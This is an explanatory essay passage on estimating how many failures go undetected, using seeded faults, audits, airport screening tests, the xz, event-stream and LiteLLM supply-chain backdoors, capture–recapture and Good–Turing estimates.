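The match is a crude example of a *seeded fault*, a fault that somebody plants to measure how often a detector catches such faults. The share caught estimates *d*. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applied the method to an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The program found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a sample of 60 real papers, it found 263 mistakes that human checkers confirmed. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, those papers contain about 440 mistakes (263/0.6).

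A small number of seeds leaves *d* uncertain. If a detector catches all 30 planted faults, the rule of three still puts the upper bound on its miss rate for such faults at 10%. Detection also depends on the kind of fault. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper.

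When a passage is missing, nothing on the page makes a reader suspect it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI tools for lawyers, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. The gap between catching errors and catching omissions may be smaller for people than for machines. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

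A random audit thoroughly examines a random sample of the cases that the detector passed, without planting any failures. Say a detector has checked 10,000 cases and correctly flagged 50 failures, and an audit of 500 of the other 9,950 finds 5 more. That suggests the detector missed about 100 failures in total, so *d* is roughly 50/150, or a third. The great advantage of an audit is that the failures it finds are real, but rare failures require a large sample. If the 500 audited cases had contained no failures, there could still have been about 60 among the 9,950.

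Audits also work only if the auditor can see something that the detector couldn't. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, described an audit that met this condition in testimony to Congress. Roth was the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for screening at American airports. His office had intelligence officials check more than 900,000 airport workers with access to secure areas against a terrorism database, and they found 73 with terrorism-related codes. A code does not prove that someone is dangerous, but TSA's own checks could not have found these people, because government policy kept some of the codes from the agency. Roth's office needed eighteen months to get permission for the comparison.

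Regular checks of passed cases also make the process less dependent on the detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-assistance payments. When people reviewed only flagged cases, raising the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met their error target from 17 to 21. When people also did ordinary reviews of other cases, the number rose from 25 to 27.

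Some failures that go unnoticed at first come to light later. In breast screening, an *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) used these cancers to judge whether AI support made screening worse. HealthDay (2026) reports that among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without it, so AI support did not appear to increase the number of missed cancers.

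Counting every interval cancer as a miss would make *d* look too low, since some of these tumours were not visible when the woman was screened. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed the images for 158 cases. They judged that screeners had missed 26% and that 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the earlier screening. The other 16% were invisible on X-rays even at diagnosis. These judgements are uncertain, because a tumour is easier to see when the reviewer knows where it later appeared. Waiting also does not help with failures that never surface, such as an unnoticed break-in through the xz backdoor.

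### Airport screening

Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener's ordinary work says almost nothing about *d*. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to spot it, and the software keeps score. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, TSA retrains screeners who fall below a secret target in any month. At one European airport, screeners spotted 88% of the pictures, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

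Undercover tests have given a very different figure. Homeland Security testers posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to an ABC News report by Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The count comes from officials who spoke to reporters, because the official results are secret, as DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transpiration Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015) explains. Officials also confirmed the count to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

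Three catches in 70 attempts put *d* at about 4%, with a 95% range from roughly 1% to 12%. If screeners with that *d* find no bombs on *n* passengers, the upper limit is 70 bombs per *n* passengers, compared with 3 if the screeners were perfect.

The 88% and 4% figures are compatible because they come from different kinds of test. A projected picture always appears on the screener's screen. The undercover testers hid their items on their bodies, GAO notes, so they were testing the body scanners, pat-downs and procedures as well as the screeners. A screener could be excellent with X-ray images and still have no chance of finding a bomb that the scanner had failed to show. An assessor therefore needs a separate *d* for each kind of failure, and a high score on one kind is little evidence about the others.

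In *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?* (2015), Schneier argued that the 67 failures "demonstrate that there isn't much risk of airplane terrorism". The checkpoint's log alone can't support this conclusion, but it makes sense if we also consider how many airliners have been bombed. People would notice a bomb that destroyed an airliner, so *d* for successful attacks is close to 1. If screeners miss nearly everything and airliners still aren't blowing up, few people can be trying to bomb them.

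### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The accuracy of an estimate from seeded faults depends on how closely the seeds resemble real faults. People whose systems do badly tend to object that the seeds were unfairly hard to catch. Fishel and colleagues quote John Pistole, then the head of TSA, who told Congress in 2013 that the agency's testers were "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things better than the best real terrorists. This objection doesn't fit the 2015 tests well, since Roth testified that auditors "without any special knowledge or training" carried them out at eight airports and got consistent results.

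Seeds can also be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images and found that 34% looked wrong in some way. Some threats passed through the heel of a shoe or floated at an odd angle, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners who learn to look for such oddities will score well without getting better at finding bombs.

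TSA had a similar problem with its local undercover tests, in which people unknown to the screeners were supposed to carry banned items through. GAO reports that when a contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find people the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed in later rounds, which TSA attributed to better communication with the airports about the contractor's findings.

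The best remedy is to plant real failures from the past, including some that people missed the first time. Testers should plant them in secret and be independent of the people they are testing. They should report *d* separately for each kind of fault, since a kind that nobody catches can go unnoticed in an average. TSA reviews projected images that nearly everyone spots or nearly everyone misses, in case they are too easy or unrealistically hard. That helps keep screeners alert, but the average score then depends partly on which images the agency keeps.

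If *d* is still uncertain, an assessor can put its lowest plausible value into 3/(*dT*). Seeds that are easier to find than real faults make *d* look too high and the limit on λ too low, so the system looks safer than the evidence supports. Seeds that are too hard do little harm in a safety argument, because they only raise the limit. As a further check, *d* can be estimated from real failures, either through an audit or follow-up study or by capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between independent searches.

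### Why people miss more when there is less to find

A long clean record can lower *d*. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial X-ray images of bags. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

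Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals, who have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, also miss more when targets are rare. Over nine months they added 50 images with known cancers, and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists in a hospital. Radiologists had overlooked some of these cancers in the past. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

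The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. The researchers could not have raised the share of cancers to half in a real clinic without anybody noticing.

Players of a phone game about airport screening spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, is large. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence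 before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things does not consistently get worse.

Caruso and colleagues also found reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Small studies reported larger effects, which may mean weaker results went unpublished. The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Most workplaces give no such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. On the other hand, few of the studies used targets as rare as the ones that matter in practice.

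A fall in *d* from 88% to 70%, the difference between the laboratory and the clinic in the breast-screening study, raises the limit for λ by about a quarter. A fall from 92% to 27%, as in the game, more than triples it. If *d* falls gradually during a quiet period, the later hours of a clean record add less evidence than the earlier ones.

Threat image projection is used partly to make threats less rare, which is an obvious way to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners searched five sets of bags. They did better on the fourth set, which was full of threats, and kept some of that improvement on the fifth, where threats were rare again. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets did no better than having two people check each image,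 and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn".

A second reader won't catch every missed failure either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same long run of harmless cases can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same cases.

The effect also complicates the measurement of *d*. Seeding makes faults more common, so people checking for them may perform better during the test than afterwards. Evans and colleagues inserted their cases slowly for this reason. The share of images with cancer still rose from about 0.3% to 1%, but they thought this change was too small to matter.

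### Failures that hide on purpose

Accidents don't target a detector's weaknesses, but an attacker can choose the kind of failure it handles worst. If there are ten equally common kinds of failure, and a detector catches 95% of nine kinds and 5% of the tenth, then *d* for accidents is the average, 86%, and the limit on λ is about 3.5/*T*. An attacker who knows the detector will use the tenth kind every time, so *d* is 5%. With the same clean record, the limit on the rate of attacks is then 60/*T*, about 17 times the limit for accidents.

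According to Roth's testimony, 17 of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001 were unknown to the intelligence agencies, and al-Qaeda had recruited many of them for that reason. A test of how well the agencies recognised known terrorists would not have shown whether they could detect these 17.

An attacker may also be able to lower *d* directly, as Jia Tan did by redirecting the bug reports on xz. If somebody had planted ordinary memory bugs in the library in early 2024, the existing tools might well have caught most of them. The fraction caught would have been a fair estimate of *d* for honest mistakes, but not for the backdoor.

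To estimate *d* for deliberate failures, testers have to know the detector and try to get past it. Pistole's complaint is then much weaker, because a "super terrorist" is the right tester if real attackers might be as well informed. *Covert Testing*, an explanation on TSA's website, says that once officers consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers devise harder ones. Screening could therefore improve over several years while the score stays level. Testers can also try only the methods they think of, so the detector might still be unable to detect some other method, and that possibility still limits what an absence of detected failures can show.

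λ also depends on what attackers believe about *d*. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), Schneier repeats his view that screeners don't need to catch every bomb, or even most of them, because a decent chance of arrest is enough to deter a terrorist. But he thinks a 95% failure rate is bad because somebody could plan an attack around it. If airports had a clean record partly because attackers overestimated the screeners, news of the 67 failures could have raised λ without any change at the checkpoints.

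## Estimating hidden failures from discoveries made by chance

Planting faults lets people measure *d* in advance. After a chance discovery, they have to work backwards from one real failure to estimate how many others are still there. Statisticians have several methods for this, but most need more than one discovery.

### One discovery and the failures it stands for

The simplest method is *inverse weighting*. If people notice each failure with probability *d*, each failure they notice represents about 1/*d* failures. If *d* is 0.05, one discovery gives an estimate of 1/0.05 = 20 failures, including the one found.

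That figure is very uncertain. If failures and discoveries happen at random, the number of discoveries follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. After one discovery, the 95% interval for the average number of discoveries runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by 0.05 gives an expected total of anywhere from about 0.5 to 111 failures. (The lower end can be less than one because it is an average over many possible histories.) More discoveries narrow the range:

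| Discoveries | Estimated total if *d* = 0.05 | 95% interval for the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| 10 | 200 | 96 to 368 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,627 to 2,433 |

One discovered case is weak evidence of how many failures there are, because very different totals would produce it about equally often. If each failure has a 5% chance of being found, the chance of finding exactly one is 5% when there is only one failure and 3% when there are 100.

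Another problem is that few people estimate the number of hidden backdoors until somebody has found one, which makes the estimates too high on average. Suppose there is only one backdoor, with a 1 in 20 chance of being found. The estimate is 20 if somebody finds it and zero if nobody does. The average is 1, which is correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But if people do the calculation only after a discovery, they leave out the zeros, and every estimate is at least 20.

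### Whether a lucky discovery means a low detection probability

The value of 0.05 was only an assumption. People who argue that xz implies many undiscovered backdoors tend to infer a low *d* from how Freund found the xz backdoor. They reason that he needed a string of coincidences, so discoveries like his must be very rare and *d* must be tiny.

This confuses two probabilities. The coincidences show that Freund was unlikely to find the backdoor in the way he did, whereas *d* is the chance that anybody finds it in any way. Every lottery winner has beaten odds of millions to one, yet somebody wins most weeks. If the separate routes to discovery have chances *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and are independent, then

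*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃)…

The chance that at least one person makes the discovery, *d*, is close to the sum of the individual chances when that sum is small. Suppose 20,000 people run a test version of Linux, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per month of noticing something odd and pursuing it. The chances add up to 0.4, and the exact formula gives a *d* of 33% for the month. Whoever makes the discovery will still have an account full of coincidences, because that person's own chance was 0.002%.

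Some of the coincidences in the xz story were also less rare than they sound. When andresfreund listed them on LWN, a commenter asked whether random login attempts by a botnet had led to the backdoor's discovery. Automated programs try to log in to almost any server they can reach, so many other machines would have had the same failed logins using up processor time. Red Hat's testers could also have found the backdoor by investigating the valgrind errors.

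None of this shows that *d* was high. Most people who run test versions never profile their login server, and thousands of routes that each have almost no chance of leading to discovery can still add up to a small chance. The routes also weren't independent, since Tan's supposed fix for the valgrind errors weakened every route that began with those errors. Freund's luck is therefore poor evidence about whether *d* was high or low, and an assessor needs another way to estimate it.

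### What the waiting time shows

One such way is to look at how long the discovery took. Freund made the backdoor public 34 days after Tan released the first version that contained it. If discovery is equally likely on any day, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that the backdoor is still secret after *t* days is

e^(−*t*/*M*)

where *M* is the mean waiting time for backdoors of this kind. The best single estimate of *M* is 34 days. To get a 95% interval, we discard the values of *M* that would make a wait of 34 days surprisingly long or surprisingly short. If *M* were 9 days, the chance of waiting at least 34 would be only about 2.5%. If it were 3.7 years, the chance of a discovery within 34 days would be about 2.5%. Everything in between fits.

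If the mean time to discovery were 9 days, practically all such backdoors would be found within two months, but if it were 3.7 years, about three-quarters would still be undiscovered after a year. A single waiting time therefore can't settle the dispute between those who think open review works and those who think many backdoors remain.

A constant rate is also a rough assumption. The backdoor became harder to find on 9 March, when version 5.6.1 removed the valgrind errors, and it would have become easier to find once the stable distributions had put it on millions more machines.

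More seriously, the interval ignores the fact that we know about the xz backdoor only because somebody found it. Someone doing this calculation in early December 2026 could know about a backdoor from February 2024 only if it was found within about 1,015 days. If the mean waiting time is very long, the few backdoors found in that period are about equally likely to be found at any point in it, so 34/1,015 of them, or 3.3%, are found in the first 34 days. That is more than the 2.5% cut-off, so allowing for this selection removes the upper limit of 3.7 years, and the data are compatible with backdoors that are almost never found.

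### Other backdoors that gave themselves away

If one case is too few, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Two others have good first-hand accounts.

Event-stream was a popular JavaScript package that programmers downloaded from npm's public registry. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) recounts that an attacker talked their way into maintaining the package and, on 9 September 2018, made it depend on flatmap-stream, a package that contained malicious code. The code stole from users of the wallet app Copay who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. It did nothing in any other project, so most people who had installed it had no damage to notice.

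But the attacker had used an outdated function, and the latest version of Node.js, the program that runs such code, printed a warning about it. People saw the warning when they started nodemon, a development tool that relied on event-stream. In the discussion *Deprecation warning at start*, several users confirmed that they saw it too, and one posted a trace that led to flatmap-stream. Another user, FallingSnow, followed the trace to code that looked deliberately scrambled. Snyk's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) dates FallingSnow's suspicion to 20 November, 72 days after the attacker added the dependency. Copay first said it had released nothing containing the code, then confirmed that several public versions contained it.

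The newer case is LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many providers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone uploaded a malicious version to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, on 24 March. The malware ran whenever Python started, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to the attacker. It also launched another copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM, noticed the attack because one of its engineers' machines crashed this way. The runaway copying was a bug in the malware, and according to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked that without it the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

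| Attack | Time until discovery | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| xz (2024) | 34 days | Processor time and memory errors |
| event-stream (2018) | 72 days | Warning about an outdated function |
| LiteLLM (2026) | 1 hour 19 minutes | Crashed computer |

The longest wait is more than a thousand times the shortest, so a single discovery rate describes all three poorly. Exposure depends on the number of downloads as well as the number of days. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before PyPI blocked them, about two and a half hours after the upload.

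Both newer cases support the point about many routes. Several people saw the event-stream warning independently, and PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, though some may have come from people who had read about the attack elsewhere. If FutureSearch's engineer had been on holiday, somebody else would very probably have reported the LiteLLM attack that day.

However, nearly all of these routes began with the same mistake by the attacker. A participant in the nodemon discussion pointed out that the newer function's name differs from the old one's by only two letters, and thought the theft might have continued for years had the attacker used the newer function. Adding up routes shows that *d* is high for an attack that crashes computers or prints warnings, but it can't show how often attackers make such mistakes. Karpathy's remark may be a little too pessimistic, since organised detection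 was nearly as fast when the same campaign compromised another package, telnyx. Users reported it after 1 hour 45 minutes, and PyPI credits its group of trusted reporters, whose reports trigger an automatic block.

A collection of discovered attacks is a biased sample, and adding more doesn't remove the bias. Imagine 200 backdoors, half planted by careless attackers and half by careful ones. The careless attackers' backdoors take a month to discover on average, and the careful attackers' take a hundred years. After five years, people have found all 100 of the first kind and about 5 of the second. The average wait among these 105 is between two and three months, and nearly all of them involve an attacker's blunder. An analyst who had only those cases might conclude that backdoors rarely last long, even though 95 of the 200 are still in place.

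### Estimating the total from an overlap

*Capture–recapture* avoids having to guess *d* by estimating it from two searches of the same thing. Suppose one team reviews a program and finds 20 faults. A second team, which hasn't seen the first team's results, finds 15, and 6 of those are among the first team's 20. The second team therefore found 6/20, or 30%, of a set of faults known to exist. If it also found 30% of all the faults, then its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 15/0.3 = 50. The general formula is

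total ≈ (first count × second count) / number found by both

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different faults, so about 21 remain.

Biologists use the method to count animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column for computer security specialists, explains it with frogs in a pond. He recommends a small correction because the simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. The correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 47 faults here. A standard 95% interval runs from about 35 to 80, so even a decent overlap leaves a lot of uncertainty.

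The method assumes that a fault found in one search is no more or less likely than any other fault to be found in the second. This can be false even if the two teams never communicate, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each team finds an easy fault with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.05. On average, each team finds 20 faults (16 easy and 4 hard), and 13 of these are found by both teams, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 20 × 20/13, or about 31 faults, instead of 100. The overlap is large because both teams found the easy faults, but it looks like evidence that few faults remain.

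The estimate will be far too high, however, if the teams divide the program between them, because they will find few, if any, of the same faults. If they find none in common, the simple formula gives no estimate.

Geer repeats advice from Vander Wiel and Votta, who simulated such violations in 1993 for reviews of software designs. They suggested grouping faults that are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each group. In the example, this gives the right totals if the overlaps equal their averages, since the easy group gives 16 × 16/12.8 = 20 and the hard group 4 × 4/0.2 = 80. But an average overlap of 0.2 means that about four times in five the teams share no hard faults, so there is no overlap to divide by. Vander Wiel and Votta also require that some of the faults in each group were found by more than one reviewer. The hard group is the one likely to fail this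 condition, and it matters most.

A well-hidden backdoor is an extreme case of a fault that is hard to find. If neither team has any real chance of finding it, it adds nothing to either team's count or to the overlap, so the estimate is the same whether or not it exists. Capture–recapture can therefore estimate only how many findable faults remain undiscovered.

Geer also describes a method that needs only one team. The team searches twice with the same effort, removing whatever it finds the first time, and the drop in the catch indicates how much of the population the first search removed. If someone catches 78 frogs and then 57, the pond originally held about 78²/(78 − 57), or 290. Geer suggests applying this method to software patches. If people keep finding flaws at a steady pace despite fixing them, there are probably too many flaws for the fixes to make much difference.

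The assumption of equal effort has since become hard to defend. *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, an article in Linux Pro Magazine, reports that the number of vulnerabilities found in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose from under 500 for version 6.14 to about 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. It attributes the increase to AI tools that find flaws faster, including some flaws that may have been there for years. The removal formula would give a meaningless estimate here, because it works only when the second catch is smaller than the first.

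### How often two people find the same flaw

Software companies collect data for a rough version of capture–recapture whenever two people report the same security flaw. The *rediscovery rate* is the share of known flaws that someone else also finds. It estimates *d* for everyone else who is looking, for flaws of that type and over that period. Governments care about this rate because their intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret to use them, and keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous if others are likely to find it.

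Two research groups published very different figures in 2017 for how often outsiders discover secret software flaws. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private collection of 207 exploits gathered over 14 years. Exploits are programs that take advantage of flaws, and these flaws were secret when the exploits were written. According to the passages quoted by Flashpoint (2017), outsiders discovered 5.76% of the flaws in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

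Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records of reported flaws instead. The first version, in July, put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. They then learned that some of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly, or from one person who had filed several reports. After checking the records by hand they published a corrected version in October:

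| Software | Serious flaws | Found more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Flashpoint's article, Risk Based Security, a firm that maintained a vulnerability database, criticized RAND's rate as far too low and said nobody could check it because the data were private. The firm also built its own dataset from Microsoft's acknowledgements to show how easily the choice of data can bias such a rate. In one case, Microsoft had credited nine different researchers with finding the same flaw.

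The two rates probably differ mostly because they describe different flaws. RAND's collection came from professionals who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and they may have used different techniques from people looking for flaws to report. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had chosen to report, often for a reward. Within that group, easier flaws seem to turn up more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told them its rate was 16.9% for the most serious flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

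Herr and colleagues think their method still misses some rediscoveries. Once a company has published a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count covers only the weeks or months between the first report and the fix. The records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had existed for years when a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's own list credits only the engineer.

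RAND's collection is the closer comparison for deliberately hidden backdoors, because its owners also had reasons to avoid discovery. Herr and colleagues note that other people had already discovered one of five serious flaws in a leak from America's National Security Agency. That is a rate of 20%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from under 1% to over 70%.

Later work with more data found rediscovery rates between the two 2017 figures. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 30,000 reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. For versions in general use, the rediscovery rate was 8.6% in Chromium and 9.3% in Firefox. They note that these rates depend on how many people are looking and for how long. The rate was only 4.3% in Chromium's development versions, but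 far fewer outsiders had reported flaws in them, and developers fixed those flaws in 12 days on average, compared with 81 days for versions in general use.

AI tools now seem to be pushing the rate up. Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux kernel security, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most of the recent reports were correct. The list also received duplicates every day, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before". Later that April, another kernel maintainer, Greg KH (2026), reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were finding the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

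It would be premature to conclude from a growing overlap that few flaws are left, even though the capture–recapture formula would imply it. A participant in the same exchange advised developers to assume that any language model will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question. If so, people with similar models are more like one team searching twice than two independent teams, and their findings overlap a lot even when many flaws are beyond the reach of both. The rising number of flaws per kernel release also suggests that many remain. The duplicates are good evidence that *d* has risen for the flaws these tools can find, but weak evidence about the rest.

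### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

Capture–recapture counts individual faults. A related set of methods sorts a single list of failures into kinds and estimates what share of failures belongs to kinds that haven't appeared yet. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the basic method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War.

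Suppose a hospital has 1,000 reports of equipment failures and sorts them by cause. Some causes appear hundreds of times, but 12 of them appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimator* puts the chance that the next report has an entirely new cause at

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations = 12/1,000 = 1.2%

To see why, we can set aside each report in turn and check whether its cause appears in the other 999. Exactly 12 of the 1,000 reports have a cause that appears in no other. Each of these was in effect a surprise given the others, so about 1.2% of reports are surprises.

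This gives the combined probability of all the unseen causes but not how many there are. For that the ecologist Anne Chao used the kinds seen twice as well. Her estimate of the number of unseen kinds is

(kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

If 4 causes appear exactly twice in the hospital's 1,000 reports, the estimate is 144/8 = 18 unreported causes. This is a lower bound, because there could be many causes so rare that almost none of them appear in 1,000 reports.

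Both formulas need a reasonably long list, and the three backdoors above are too few to tell us much. Each was found through a different kind of clue, so every kind appears once and Good–Turing gives 3/3, a 100% chance that the next discovery will come from a new kind of clue.

Software testing produces much longer lists. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Often it runs for a week and finds nothing, and the tester has to decide how strongly that suggests the program is safe. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the tester as an ecologist surveying a rainforest, where each input is an animal and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. A dangerous bug that nobody has triggered counts as an unseen species, so the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals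 a new bug. Good–Turing can estimate this limit even when there have been no crashes.

Böhme tested the idea by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of just over eight months of running time, and the estimates were reasonably accurate. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers a bug, and usually a tighter one. But Good–Turing also estimates how much of the program's behaviour the tests have yet to reach. If many paths have appeared only once after a week, there are probably many more to find, and the absence of crashes reflects an unfinished search.

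The count of singletons can mislead when kinds arrive in groups. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which 99 test runs leave 4 pieces of code that have run only once, for an estimate of 4%. The hundredth run enters a rarely used branch and passes through about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of singletons jumps to 1,021 and the estimate to 1,021/100, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the test runs that contain at least one singleton. There are 3, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth. Anyone who applies Good–Turing to incident reports should take the same care, because a single power cut can produce dozens of "new" failures that are really one event.

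Even a good estimate covers only what the search could have reached. Böhme explicitly limits the guarantee to vulnerabilities that the fuzzer's inputs can trigger and its checks can recognise. In 2018, Google's oss-fuzz was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for the projects it tested. But Tan had turned off the feature that the backdoor needed in the version of xz that oss-fuzz was running. A Good–Turing estimate from those tests could have been perfectly accurate about that version and still have given no information about the backdoor.

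## Judging what stopped a near miss

The methods so far count failures but don't measure how close each one came to doing harm. Suppose a brick falls from a scaffold and lands on the pavement a metre from a pedestrian, while at another building site a brick falls into a safety net. Both sites have had one falling brick and no injuries, but only the people at the second site have good reason to expect the next brick to be harmless too.

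### A test for luck

To tell such cases apart, an assessor can hold the hazard fixed, vary the incidental details and ask how often harm would follow. At the first site, the hazard is a brick falling onto a street that people use, and the incidental details are when it fell and where people were standing. If pedestrians take up 5% of the pavement at a typical moment, about one falling brick in 20 will hit somebody. At the second site, the timing hardly matters because the net is there all day.

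The net is a *barrier*, something designed to stop a failure from becoming an incident. A near miss stopped by a barrier is some evidence that the barrier works. If chance stopped it, people have learned that the failure can happen, but they have no reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

Many near misses are stopped by something between pure luck and a reliable barrier. A torn net may catch only half the bricks, or bricks may fall only at night, when the street is empty. Nobody designed the empty street as protection, but it is dependable until a bar opens across the road. Nobody will think to check on it, because it isn't on any list of barriers.

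A barrier stopped the strangers who asked to take over a popular JavaScript project in 2024, since the project's security policies would presumably have kept them out in any other week too. The xz backdoor is harder to judge. Freund found it by luck, but whether everyone else escaped by luck depends on *d*, which nobody knows, and on whether the systemd change would have arrived in time if he hadn't.

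Philosophers have a version of this test, the *modal account of luck*, which Pritchard (2015) restated and defended. On this account, an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in most of the closest possible worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. Winning a lottery is lucky because the same ticket would have lost if the balls had tumbled slightly differently.

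A common objection is that the answer depends on which conditions are held fixed, and people can reasonably disagree about that. If the brick fell on a quiet Sunday, they might disagree about whether Sunday is part of the hazard or an incidental detail. A safety assessor is trying to predict what happens next, so they can hold fixed whatever will be the same next time and vary everything else. If the builders work only on Sundays, Sunday stays fixed.

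The modal account is also stricter than an assessor needs. A brick that would hit somebody one time in 20 misses in most nearby worlds, so a pedestrian who escapes it is not lucky by this definition. But few people would accept those odds every day. For judging safety, the frequency of harm matters more than whether the escape counts as lucky.

### Adding up near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been estimating such frequencies for decades. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), a review group recommended in 1978 that potentially serious events get a full risk analysis as they occur. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

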